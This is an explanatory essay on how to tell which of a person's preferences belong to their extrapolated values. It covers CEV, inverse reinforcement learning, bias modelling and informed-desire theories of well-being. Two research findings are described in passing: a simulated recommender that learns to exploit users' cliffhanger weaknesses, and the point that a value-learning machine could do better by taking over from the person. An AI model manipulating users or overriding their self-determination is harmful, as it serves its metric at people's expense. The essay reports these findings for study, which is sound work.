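# How to tell which preferences belong to a person's extrapolated values

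## Why a person's extrapolated values leave some of their preferences out

A person's extrapolated values are what that person would want after a specified improvement in their knowledge, reasoning and self-understanding. The idea is old in moral philosophy. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Muehlhauser and Williamson, 2013) recounts that Henry Sidgwick considered in 1874 whether a man's good might be what he would desire if he foresaw all the consequences of his choices. It became a problem in artificial intelligence when Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, asked what a machine far more capable than its makers ought to aim at. He thought doing whatever people currently ask for was a poor answer, because people ask for things by mistake. But leaving out some present preferences requires a way to decide which ones count.

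In Yudkowsky's simplest case, a man called Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the request Fred's decision, and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B despite asking for box A. Yudkowsky argues that simply handing over box A would not help Fred, for several reasons. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it and would wish he had chosen differently. He wanted the box with the diamond all along, and asked for box A only because of his guess. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for box B.

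These four tests give the same result for Fred, but they can give different results in other cases. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a machine that induces bliss, whose regular users come to regard time spent in it as the highest good. Someone who enters will be neither disappointed nor sorry. But if that person now cares about other things more than pleasure, a test based on their present wants will count against entering.

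A preference is a disposition to favour one option or outcome over another, and it can show in choice, speech or feeling. Fred's preference for box A is instrumental, because he wants the box only to get the diamond. A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake. The story treats the diamond as a terminal value, though a real Fred would probably want it for the money. The distinction can be hard to apply, especially to the wish to go on living, but it explains much of what goes wrong in ordinary requests. An instrumental preference rests on beliefs about how to get something else, so any mistake in those beliefs carries over to the preference.

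This matters for value learning, the attempt to infer what people value from their behaviour, statements or other data so that a machine can act on it. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the task into learning how well each option serves each value, such as fairness, and then learning how a particular person weighs those values against one another. Language models are usually trained more crudely. Developers collect people's judgements about which answers are better and adjust the model accordingly, and *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that this substitutes preferences for values. The practice assumes that preferences represent values adequately, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as fully as possible, and that fitting a model to preference data is a sound way to make it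 safe. Fred is a small counterexample to the first assumption, at least if the data record that he asked for box A but not his reason.

### What each clause of CEV adds

To get from Fred's decision to his volition, we have to ask what he would want if he had more facts, more time or fewer biases. This hypothetical change is called idealisation. Yudkowsky's version is part of his proposal of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which an AI would act on humankind's extrapolated wishes where these agree. Extrapolated wishes are the ones we would have if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were".

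"Knew more" handles the boxes. It replaces Fred's false belief with a true one and leaves the rest of him alone.

The "thought faster" clause applies to people who have the facts but have not worked out what follows from them. Yudkowsky's example is someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who after another week of thought would see, and prefer, a way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. He extends the clause to cover thinking better as well as longer. It also covers moral argument. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes a person who wants revenge on a rival family but would change their mind after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations.

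The condition "were more the people we wished we were" has a different kind of effect. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve, and explains that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. Yudkowsky supposes that we can look into Fred's mind and see that he hates Steve and that his explanation is a rationalisation. We also see that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. He will one day stop believing in celestial beings, but his wish to be free of hatred will grow. If we reduce the hatred in our model of Fred, he repudiates the murder and is horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition, based on an aspiration Fred already has and a forecast of how he would see things once he had fulfilled it.

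Whoever runs the procedure might impose their own notion of a better person. To prevent this, Yudkowsky starts the extrapolation from the person as they are. Asking what conception of wisdom Fred would choose if he were wiser is circular, because "wiser" already assumes a conception of wisdom. Instead, one can ask what he would choose if he knew more and thought faster, then ask the resulting Fred the same question, keeping track of how far he has moved from the Fred who could still follow the explanation. The clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" also gives Fred a say over the inputs. Before extrapolating his volition, one asks whether he wants a given desire to count towards it.

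An AI following CEV for humankind as a whole would extrapolate people's wishes, taking into account how people would influence one another. It would act only where those wishes strongly agreed, and it would give more weight to firm, settled wishes than to weak or confused ones. Where the wishes diverged, as they presumably would over pizza toppings, it would leave the choice open.

### How a present preference comes to be spurious

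A spurious preference is one that a person has now but that is not part of their extrapolated values. *Positive Alignment* (2026) summarises the case for expecting many of them, which is that people today may well be confused, biased, ignorant, inconsistent and self-destructive. These faults have to be corrected in different ways.

Preferences based on false beliefs about means are the easy case. Muehlhauser and Williamson give the example of someone who reaches for a glass of bleach, believing it is water. In a comment under their article, Yudkowsky describes how a machine might handle this. An accurate model of the person will predict that they drink the bleach. If the model keeps the person's terminal values separate from their beliefs about the world, the machine can replace those beliefs with its own more accurate ones and rerun the decision, which now results in choosing water. This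 method depends on separating values from beliefs, but Yudkowsky expects any faithful model of human decisions to be highly messy.

A person can have every fact right and still reason badly. In Carlsmith's example, Francene prefers a holiday in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. If she starts with a ticket to Los Angeles and is willing to pay a dollar for each trade up, she will swap it for San Francisco, then New York, then Los Angeles, ending where she began but three dollars poorer. Carlsmith supposes that on reflection she would rank New York first and Los Angeles last. Only her reflection, not the cycle of preferences itself, shows which of the three was the mistake.

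The way questions are asked can make a person's preferences look circular. Arbital describes a person who picks onions over pineapple, pineapple over mushrooms and mushrooms over onions, and notes that an experimenter can produce this pattern by arranging three items so that each pair brings a different quality to mind. The same person might choose easily if offered all three toppings at once. In a case like this, at least one of the recorded preferences is an artefact of the questioning. Artefacts are hard to rule out in principle, because there are infinitely many possible comparisons and any survey has to select a few. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that nobody can make that selection without already having some theory of what values are.

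Disowned desires involve no error of fact or logic. Harriet, another of Carlsmith's characters, feels a sadistic desire for her co-worker to fail and suffer, and wishes she did not feel it. She may be right about what failure would do to him. The only reason to exclude the desire is that another part of her objects to it, which leaves open why that part should speak for her. Arbital concedes this difficulty when it lists greater self-control among the improvements, since someone still has to decide which parts of the self get to control the others.

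A person's extrapolated values also leave out desires implanted in a way that bypasses their judgement. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* imagines a pill that makes whoever takes it think it right to murder twelve-year-olds. Nobody considering the pill should reason that the murders will be fine once they have swallowed it, so the extrapolation must work from the mind as it was beforehand. Persuasion is harder to judge. Carlsmith considers a rule of distrusting any influence that would have worked whatever its content. The rule applies to an orator who can convince people of anything, but also to love of one's home town, which would have attached itself to another town just as readily. It does not apply to a novel, free of falsehoods and logical errors, that regularly turns altruists into egoists, because the novel's effect depends on its content. An altruist who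 hears about the novel may well call it brainwashing, but will call it insight after reading it.

### Evidence of a value, or the definition of one

Whether there is a correct verdict on that novel depends on whether the criterion we use is evidence of a person's values or a definition of them. Many philosophers have favoured the criterion that a preference belongs to someone's values if they would still have it if fully informed. If this is evidence, meeting the criterion makes the preference more likely to be genuine, as a fever makes an infection more likely, but other evidence may outweigh it. If it is a definition, being among the person's values just means being a preference they would still have if fully informed.

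*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) quotes and disputes an argument by the philosopher David Enoch, who illustrates the difference with a watch. We keep the battery charged because the time is what it is regardless of the watch, and a charged watch tracks it better. If the time were by definition whatever the watch showed, a flat battery wouldn't matter, because no reading could be wrong. Enoch thinks that people who define a person's good by their idealised desires are in this position. In his view, they want to say that information improves desires as charging improves a watch, but their definition leaves no independent fact for the desires to track better.

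*On the limits of idealized values* reaches the same conclusion using the example of a robot, Clippy, whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips!" into a slot in its design. Clippy's behaviour reveals its goal, and anyone unsure how to interpret the behaviour can check the slot. Carlsmith assumes that humans have no such slot, only a jumble of beliefs, feelings and habits that idealisation is supposed to make coherent. With enough rewiring, the same brain could be made to yield a person who wants to eat bricks. Everyone rejects that procedure. But if values just are the output of the right procedure, nobody can say that the rewiring gets the person's values wrong, because there is nothing to get wrong until we have picked a procedure.

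Sobel has a good but limited reply, which compares idealisation to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tester has the taster clean their palate between flavours, varies the order and makes sure that no toothpaste lingers. These precautions give the taster an accurate impression of what eating each flavour is like, so they have a point even though the tester has no idea which flavour will win and does not believe in a true favourite apart from the taster's liking. Sobel thinks that idealisation likewise gives a person an accurate impression of what living a given life would be like. A desire that rests on a false picture of its object is in a sense not for that object as it really is, so even someone who believes that desires make things good has a reason to prefer informed ones.

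This answers Enoch when a preference rests on a mistaken picture, as it does for Fred and the drinker of bleach. It is a much weaker answer for Harriet, who pictures her co-worker's suffering accurately, and for the Fred who hates Steve. Those cases are why Yudkowsky needed his clause about the people we wish we were. Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Writers use CEV in different ways. Muehlhauser and Williamson treat its application to a single person as evidence of what that person values. They suggest an AI could use it to learn those values accurately enough for the purpose, without claiming that it settles every case. Arbital's entry on the moral theory instead identifies what is right, for a given person at a given moment, with the result of extrapolating that person's mind. It still allows for error, as in counting apples on a table, where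 the number is fixed but people can miscount. Since no one can carry out the extrapolation, anyone can be wrong about its result. But this only allows for mistakes in estimating the result, and provides no way to discover that the procedure itself was wrong.

One response is to look for a check that doesn't depend on what anyone wants. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) criticises CEV as "volitional all the way down" and proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that holds regardless of what idealised people would prefer. If idealised humanity approved of some kindly deception, a system following CEV would carry it out, but the floor would forbid it. The floor limits what a machine does to Fred, but it doesn't help to tell which of his preferences are his.

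### Two ways to be wrong

Anyone who acts on a guess about another person's values can err by counting a preference that does not belong or by discarding one that does. Arbital gives an example of each. A friend asks for orange juice, not knowing that the juice in the refrigerator is poisonous, and a helper who pours it treats a spurious preference as a real one. A vegetarian would enjoy pepperoni more than any other pizza topping, and a helper who serves it for that reason wrongly discards the preference not to eat meat. Yudkowsky fears that an AI with a short list of principles would make the second error on a larger scale. He thinks people have hundreds of drives, and that a machine serving only ten of them might protect everyone from harm by taking away their liberty.

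Yudkowsky thinks the right policy depends on who is helping. Another human should accept Fred's decision if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people extrapolate one another badly and are too fond of interfering with others for their own good. But if a genie warns Fred that his wish is dangerous, then grants it because Fred told it to stop arguing, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between that and shooting Fred.

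Yudkowsky suggests that an AI should give more weight to an extrapolated self's warnings than to its positive instructions. If our unimaginably distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot follow, this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a decent reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. That seems sensible for the fate of a species. For one person it is less safe than it sounds, because vetoing what Fred is asking for now also discards one of his preferences.

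## Why behaviour alone cannot show which preferences are genuine

Avoiding both errors requires evidence about which of a person's preferences are genuine, and the most plentiful evidence is what the person does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and the machine works out how to act. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, starts from someone's actions and tries to infer the reward function behind them. Most methods assume that the person acts optimally, apart from random slips. But people err systematically, so a learner has to use the same behaviour to work out both what they want and how they go wrong in pursuing it.

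Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that we cannot infer a person's preferences from their behaviour without further assumptions. They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. A policy specifies what someone does in every situation. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. They assume that the learner trying to infer R already knows the whole policy, which makes its task as easy as possible.

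### Two actions in three situations

Suppose that Ana could smoke at breakfast, at work and at parties, but does so only at parties. Most people would guess that she prefers not to smoke and gives in when her friends light up. The table gives three other explanations, with the reward for refraining first and the reward for smoking second.

| Situation | What Ana does | Rational planner | Anti-rational planner | Planner that ignores reward |
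|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast | Refrains | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Work | Refrains | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Party | Smokes | 0, 1 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

The rational planner picks the action with the higher reward, so Ana always does what she wants. The anti-rational planner picks the action with the lower reward, so she always does the opposite of what she wants. With the third planner, she wants nothing and acts from fixed habit. All three explanations fit her behaviour perfectly, and so does the common-sense one, in which refraining always has the higher reward but her planner fails at parties.

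Ana's behaviour rules out none of the possible reward functions, which we can show by counting. If we record only which action Ana prefers in each situation, there are eight possible reward functions and eight possible policies. A planner assigns one policy to each reward function, so there are 8⁸ planners, or 16,777,216. For each reward function, 2,097,152 of these planners produce what Ana does. A learner that starts by treating all planners as equally likely therefore assigns the same probabilities to Ana's wants after observing her as before. The general theorem has a one-line proof: for any policy and any reward function, the planner that always returns that policy will return it for that reward function.

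Inverse reinforcement learning has long faced milder ambiguities. For example, doubling all of Ana's rewards would change neither her behaviour nor her preferences. And if she were perfectly rational, watching her in enough different environments would narrow down her rewards. But more watching doesn't help here, because the learner already knows everything she would do.

None of this matters for prediction. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* illustrates this with scientific theories: if two of them make identical predictions, no data will ever change their relative probability, and we can use either. But the ambiguity matters for a machine that acts on Ana's behalf. If the machine accepts the first column of rewards, it will offer her cigarettes at parties, and if it accepts the second, it will offer them at breakfast. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the risk by regret, the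 difference between what a policy achieves and the best that any policy could achieve. Whatever a machine does, its regret will be at least half of the worst possible under some reward function that the person's behaviour can't rule out.

### Why the simplest explanation is no help

When several explanations fit the same data, we usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair gives the policy, and this step takes very little code, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three pairs in the table need very little code beyond the policy. "Reward whatever she does" is about a line, and so is "pick the highest reward". These pairs are therefore about as simple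 as any explanation of Ana's behaviour can be.

The sensible explanation is probably more complex, at least for a real person. It has to specify how strong each bias is. Anchoring, for example, is the effect of irrelevant numbers on judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation must also specify which behaviour is mistaken, and judgements about that vary between cultures, within a culture, and even with the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim about complexity as a conjecture, since nobody has a formal definition of a sensible explanation.

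Their other result doesn't depend on the conjecture. If you reverse the sign of both the planner and the reward function in the sensible explanation, the reversals cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same and the program grows by only a couple of minus signs. Even if the sensible explanation of Ana turned out to be very simple, simplicity would not distinguish it from one in which she wants the opposite. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation takes a single character, but they would have to know the explanation already.

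Penalising complexity in only the reward function or only the planner doesn't help either. A learner that penalises only complicated reward functions will choose the planner that ignores reward, because that planner can be paired with a reward of zero everywhere, which is as simple as a reward function gets. If the learner penalises only complicated planners, it will choose the rational or the anti-rational one.

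Looking inside the person's head might help, as Yudkowsky supposed when he imagined finding Fred's hatred there. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a poker player called Alice has a strong hand and calls against Bob, who is betting very confidently. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that Bob is unlikely to beat her. Or perhaps she wants to charm Bob by losing to him, and has inferred from his confidence that he will win. We could tell which if we could read her decision procedure and see whether it uses the cards or Bob's manner. But we would first have to know which part of the procedure represents the cards, and nobody has a mapping from the parts of a human brain to what they represent.

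People still routinely guess what others want, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we share assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and argue that we cannot derive them from observation alone.

### Assuming the bias in advance

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) shows how much a learner can infer about people's preferences once it has assumptions about how they err. It considers false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, in which people discount future rewards steeply at first and then more gently. If the value of a reward d days away is divided by 1 + d, a person will prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 now. But they will prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because those are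 worth about $3.44 and $3.23 now. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

In their scenario, someone walks around a small grid of streets looking for lunch. The shortest route to a vegetarian café passes a donut store. A naive discounter sets out for the café but gives in near the donuts. A sophisticated discounter foresees this and takes a longer way round. The learner calculates how probable the observed walk is under many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discount rates and random error.

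In the most interesting test, the walker went to the donut store twice and to the café once, by the long route. The learner assigned a probability of 0.59 to the walker preferring the café. A learner without the discounting assumption inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the café trip as noise. Of fifty human judges, 54 per cent also chose the café, but this is weak support because the seven-point margin of error includes an even split. The comparison with human judges also measures agreement with human guesses, and Evans and colleagues themselves want a better standard.

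The method avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result by never considering an anti-rational walker. It also assumes that discounting is a distortion and that the walker really prefers whatever has more value before discounting. Someone who thinks immediate pleasure should count in full could accept every prediction the method makes and still disagree about what the walker wants.

If the learner assumes the wrong bias, it can be badly misled. The person on the long route may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. When Evans and colleagues did not tell their judges what the walker knew, explanations based on false beliefs or simple liking did better than explanations based on temptation. A machine that had settled on temptation would interpret the detour as an effort to resist donuts, and might steer the person away from them. The opposite mistake is just as easy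 to make. A learner that assumes only random error will infer that someone who smokes every day and wishes to quit is content to smoke.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies exactly which wrong assumptions about behaviour several standard models can tolerate. It concludes that nobody will ever completely eliminate ambiguity and wrong assumptions, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

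### What recent work has added

Research in 2026 has made these limits more precise and found some ways round them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews results showing that matching an expert's behaviour is enough to imitate them but not to identify their reward function. Observing the expert in sufficiently varied environments can, however, produce a reward function that works in new ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning how to get what they want. If we assume only that their average shortfall shrinks towards zero, their behaviour reveals their favourite action in each situation but nothing general about how they rank the others. We can estimate that ranking if they make serious mistakes less often than minor ones according to a fixed formula, known as Boltzmann rationality. But following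 the formula exactly would require them to know the value of every action, which real learners don't.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to the planner-reward result. It models a user who repeatedly chooses among options with different unknown success rates and learns from the outcomes. A user with a static bias misperceives outcomes at a fixed rate. If two options succeed 80 and 60 per cent of the time and the user overlooks half of all successes, the user will behave exactly like an unbiased person whose options succeed 40 and 30 per cent of the time. An observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which of the two is choosing, however long they watch. In the extreme case, a user who takes every success for a failure and every failure for a success will drift towards the worst option, and will look just like an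 unbiased person for whom that option is the best. This user is an example of the anti-rational planner, with misperception as the mechanism.

Confirmation bias is easier to detect. A user with this bias discounts disappointing outcomes more heavily the more confident they already are, and may stay with an inferior option forever. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can reveal it by forcing a long enough run of failures on the user's favourite option, because an unbiased user will give up on the option and a biased one will carry on. The test can fail for static biases. A user who overlooks some successes but recognises every failure will respond to the run of failures as an unbiased user would. The test also assumes that users care only about success, but someone who keeps choosing an option after fifty failures might be loyal to it.

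Developers of language models face the same problem when they train on people's ratings of answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) treats bias as a property of each individual rating. Discounting every rating made in a situation that invites bias would also give less weight to the ratings of people who avoided it.

A learner that does identify people's biases can be dangerous, because it can exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a system that recommends one video a day and aims to have the user watch it to the end. In the simulation, whether users finish a video depends equally on how well it suits their preferences and how well it exploits their weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. A system that knew both their preferences and their weaknesses got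 users to finish about 77 per cent of its videos, but left them worse off on average than if they had done something else. A system that chose what each user would like best got them to finish about 46 per cent and left them better off.

Systems initially given only users' preferences or only their weaknesses were equally good at getting videos watched. The one given preferences did less harm at first, but more as it learned the weaknesses. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that a machine should learn values directly, because deducing them from behaviour and biases means first learning how to exploit people. The simulation illustrates this conclusion more than it tests it, since it assumes that exploiting a weakness gives the user nothing and that the system optimises only for completed views.

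Good intentions would not remove the problem entirely. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if a machine knows someone's true reward function and the person pursues it imperfectly, the machine can score higher by taking over. Their model has no term for self-determination, so it would have to be added as an assumption.

### Inferring values from other values

People also have many preferences they never have occasion to show. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had to run away from one. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that a machine could infer such values from other values, because we want most things for the sake of something else. If Miriam wants to avoid flu and believes that vaccination helps, she will probably want to be vaccinated. The machine could also infer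 from her vaccination that she wants to avoid flu, whereas a standard learner might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself.

In his formula, the value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the difference the person believes it makes to other outcomes they value. Suppose Miriam rates having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and thinks that vaccination cuts her risk from 20 to 5 per cent. If she attaches no intrinsic value to vaccination, it is still worth 15 to her. If she thought she was already immune, it would be worth nothing.

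This improves on a list of rewards because it records why Miriam wants something. It separates instrumental from terminal values, which Yudkowsky needed to do to correct the beliefs of the person reaching for bleach. But it assumes that people's values mostly fit together rationally, and it does little to show whether a terminal value belongs among a person's extrapolated values. Harriet's wish to see her co-worker suffer could have a high intrinsic value in the formula, and her disapproval of the wish would appear as just another value.

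De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a machine should do about values that rest on false beliefs. His example is whether it should help someone to smoke if they value smoking only because they wrongly think it hardly affects their health. The formula can give the value of smoking under the person's beliefs or under accurate ones, but it doesn't determine which of the two the machine should act on.

### Whether there is a consistent set of preferences to find

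In a similar project called preference purification, economists try to work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned without error. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach treats each person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and tries to recover what that inner agent wants. But psychology gives us no reason to believe in such an agent, and rational choices need a psychological explanation as much as irrational ones do.

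Infante and colleagues give the example of an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who had been given a mug typically wanted about $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at about $3.12. The experiment doesn't show which figure is the mistake, even though the difference looks irrational. Infante and colleagues accept that some errors are clear, such as choosing the more expensive of two suppliers of identical electricity. The suppliers can be ranked by price regardless of the customer's perceptions, but mugs have no such independent ranking.

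Infante and colleagues give the example of Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They imagine a version of him with unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control, but otherwise the same feelings. This Joe knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts do not settle which is better for him, and he still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, they see no principle of reasoning that he would violate by taking it. In that case Joe has no hidden preference for either, and a machine that reports one is wrong.

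The best reply is that purification doesn't need an inner agent. *The econ within or the econ above* proposes to define a person's purified preferences as those they would have if they were structurally rational, meaning that their attitudes met certain requirements of consistency. No part of their brain has to produce these preferences. If a woman cares about her health but goes on sugar binges and regrets every one, we can say that the binges are the mistake because her concern and her regret both count against them.

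This answers the charge of bad psychology, but it doesn't restore a unique answer for Joe or the mugs, because a person can become consistent in more than one way. A student could settle on either price for the mug, just as Carlsmith's Francene could resolve her circular holiday preferences by giving up any one of the three. The woman's case is easier because her other attitudes support one side. Some economists, such as Bernheim and Rangel, respond by keeping only the preferences that survive changes of presentation and accepting that some options remain unranked.

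### What a learner has to be given

A learner must first assume that people get what they want more often than they get the opposite. This rules out the explanation that Ana is anti-rational, and wants to smoke at breakfast but never does. The learner must also assume that people want something, which rules out her acting from habit alone. But these assumptions don't rule out the explanation that she wants to do exactly what she does, and a learner that accepted it would never find a spurious preference in anyone.

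So the learner also needs a view about which departures from a simple set of wants are mistakes. Evans and colleagues supplied one by treating steep discounting as a distortion, and Ana's friends supply another when they say that she gives in at parties. Any regret Ana expresses the next morning is also behaviour, and a planner could produce insincere regret as easily as it produces smoking. Treating her regret as evidence that smoking was a mistake is therefore a further assumption, though a reasonable one.

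Many of these assumptions seem too obvious to write down. One example from Gorman and Armstrong is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is bad. Others are contested, such as the rule that moral values should prevail over tastes when they conflict. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list would be far too complex to write by hand, and expect programmers to add assumptions in rounds as they see what the machine does. Until the programmers finish, the machine will work from a partly wrong account of what people want. Armstrong's later scheme for synthesising preferences starts from partial judgements like these.

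The learner should also allow for the possibility that a person has no preference. Joe may have none between cake and fruit. If so, a learner that must always produce a complete ranking will assign him a preference he doesn't have.

Finally, somebody has to decide whether the learner should interpret a person's preferences using her own beliefs or accurate ones. Ana may smoke at parties because she thinks an occasional cigarette is harmless. If so, the two sets of beliefs may give different answers about what she wants, and her behaviour cannot determine which answer the learner should act on.

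## Whether a preference survives full information

The oldest proposal for deciding whether Ana really wants to smoke at parties is to imagine correcting any false beliefs she has about cigarettes and ask whether she would still want to smoke. Philosophers have stated this criterion in two ways. On the survival test, a preference is genuine if the person would keep it when fully and vividly informed and free of reasoning errors. On the adviser test, it is genuine if that version of the person would want their actual self to have it.

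The two tests can disagree if Ana is addicted. She may crave cigarettes as much as ever after learning what they do, in which case her craving passes the survival test. But the informed Ana would probably want to be rid of it, so it fails the adviser test.

Most philosophers who developed these tests wanted to define what is good for a person, which is narrower than what the person values. A woman who knows exactly what the operation involves may still want to donate a kidney to a stranger. Sobel points out that theories of well-being based on informed desires have usually set some of those desires aside, which allows such a gift to count as a sacrifice. Her extrapolated values should still include the wish to donate.

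### From Sidgwick's forecast to Railton's adviser

In a passage that Sobel quotes, Sidgwick ties the good to what a person would desire given "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of attaining it. The emotional part matters because people can know a fact without being moved by it. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Denny knows that $10,000 given to a malaria charity would probably save several lives, but is inclined to buy a grand piano instead. If he imagined those lives more vividly, he would want to give the money away.

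In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt turned the forecast into a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the moments when they bear on the desire. Nobody may praise, blame, reward or punish the person during the procedure, so that only the facts can change what they want. Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive this procedure and irrational if it would fade. The repetition matters because many desires and aversions come from conditioning, which one reminder seldom undoes. An adult who has feared all dogs since one bit her may have to recall many times that most dogs are harmless.

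But imagining an outcome vividly can also distort a preference. A man who keeps picturing a plane crash may lose his wish to fly to his sister's wedding, even though he has learned nothing new about the odds.

Sidgwick and Brandt both ask what informed people would want for themselves, which goes wrong when the information changes what they need. Muehlhauser and Williamson give the example of someone who wants to see a film and would benefit from looking up when it starts. Their informed self has no desire to look it up because they already know. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoids this problem by making the informed self an adviser. He takes an actual person, A, and imagines A+, a version of A who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and makes no mistakes in choosing means to his ends. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual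 condition and circumstances. A+ may well want A to seek knowledge that A+ already has.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated but can't tell this from how he feels, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed counterpart, knows this and also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids. After weighing both, he would want Lonnie to want the clear liquids. Tad, another traveller in the same state, already wants them and soon feels better. Railton explains the difference by how well each man's wants fit his interests.

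On this account, the same facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances make the liquids good for him and lead Lonnie-Plus to want them for him. Railton suggests that if we had a general theory of how desires change with beliefs, we could work directly from the facts, without the imaginary adviser. That would suit a machine, since it could not consult Lonnie-Plus.

An adviser's wishes show what is good for someone only if the adviser wishes them well. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) imagines an informed self who wants leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self. We would conclude that the informed self has a perverse desire to see the actual self suffer. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would be circular, because benevolence means promoting someone's well-being, which is what we are trying to define. Railton's wording helps a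 little, since A+, the informed version of A, imagines taking A's place and so has a stake in how A's life goes. But Railton admits that A+ may be psychologically unable to set his own present desires aside.

### A smoker and a heroin user

These tests work best on errors like false beliefs about health. De Font-Reaulx's misinformed smoker would stop preferring to smoke on learning the risks, so that preference fails both tests. Someone else may know the risks, picture the last months of lung disease as clearly as a ward nurse could, and still prefer to smoke. That preference passes, and a machine that left it out would be replacing the smoker's values with those of its makers.

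If Ana is addicted, Railton expects that once she learned what her informed self wants for her, she would see that as a reason not to smoke, even if she still had the craving. He presents this as a fact about human psychology, not a logical necessity.

Heroin is harder because full information includes knowing what the drug is like. If a person can only know this by taking it, their informed self may also have the addict's craving, and heroin could then pass both tests. In a comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's article, Yudkowsky says that a version of him addicted to heroin would think it a great idea, but he doesn't want that to be a reason for a machine to give him any. He proposes that the machine predict the experiences and desires that an action would produce, then judge them by the person's present values. The prediction would include the craving, which is very bad by most people's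 present values.

A machine that judges by a person's present values can still recommend new pleasures. Sobel imagines having no desire to try pineapple, though he would love it if he did. The machine could recommend it because he presumably already values enjoying his food. It is less clear what to recommend to a man who doesn't want children but would adore them if he had them. His present values may include some concern for desires he will have later. Yudkowsky wants the machine to respect that concern without adopting the later desires at full strength. He concedes that this moves the difficulty into building the model without solving it.

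### Lives that no one person can compare

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. People's outlooks change over time, so each person has many possible informed selves. A woman's informed self at twenty may advise her to take a risky job abroad, while her informed self at sixty may advise against it. Favoring one age seems arbitrary, and combining the advice requires a way to weigh one self's concerns against another's. Full information might bring all the selves into agreement, but someone would have to show that it does.

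Muehlhauser and Williamson reply by proposing a parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A machine would simulate versions of the person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, and appoint some of them to vote and trade over the person's choices. Yudkowsky endorses this as the best model so far. He had always intended to evaluate a spread of possible outcomes, and thinks that only hardware limits how many versions the parliament can include.

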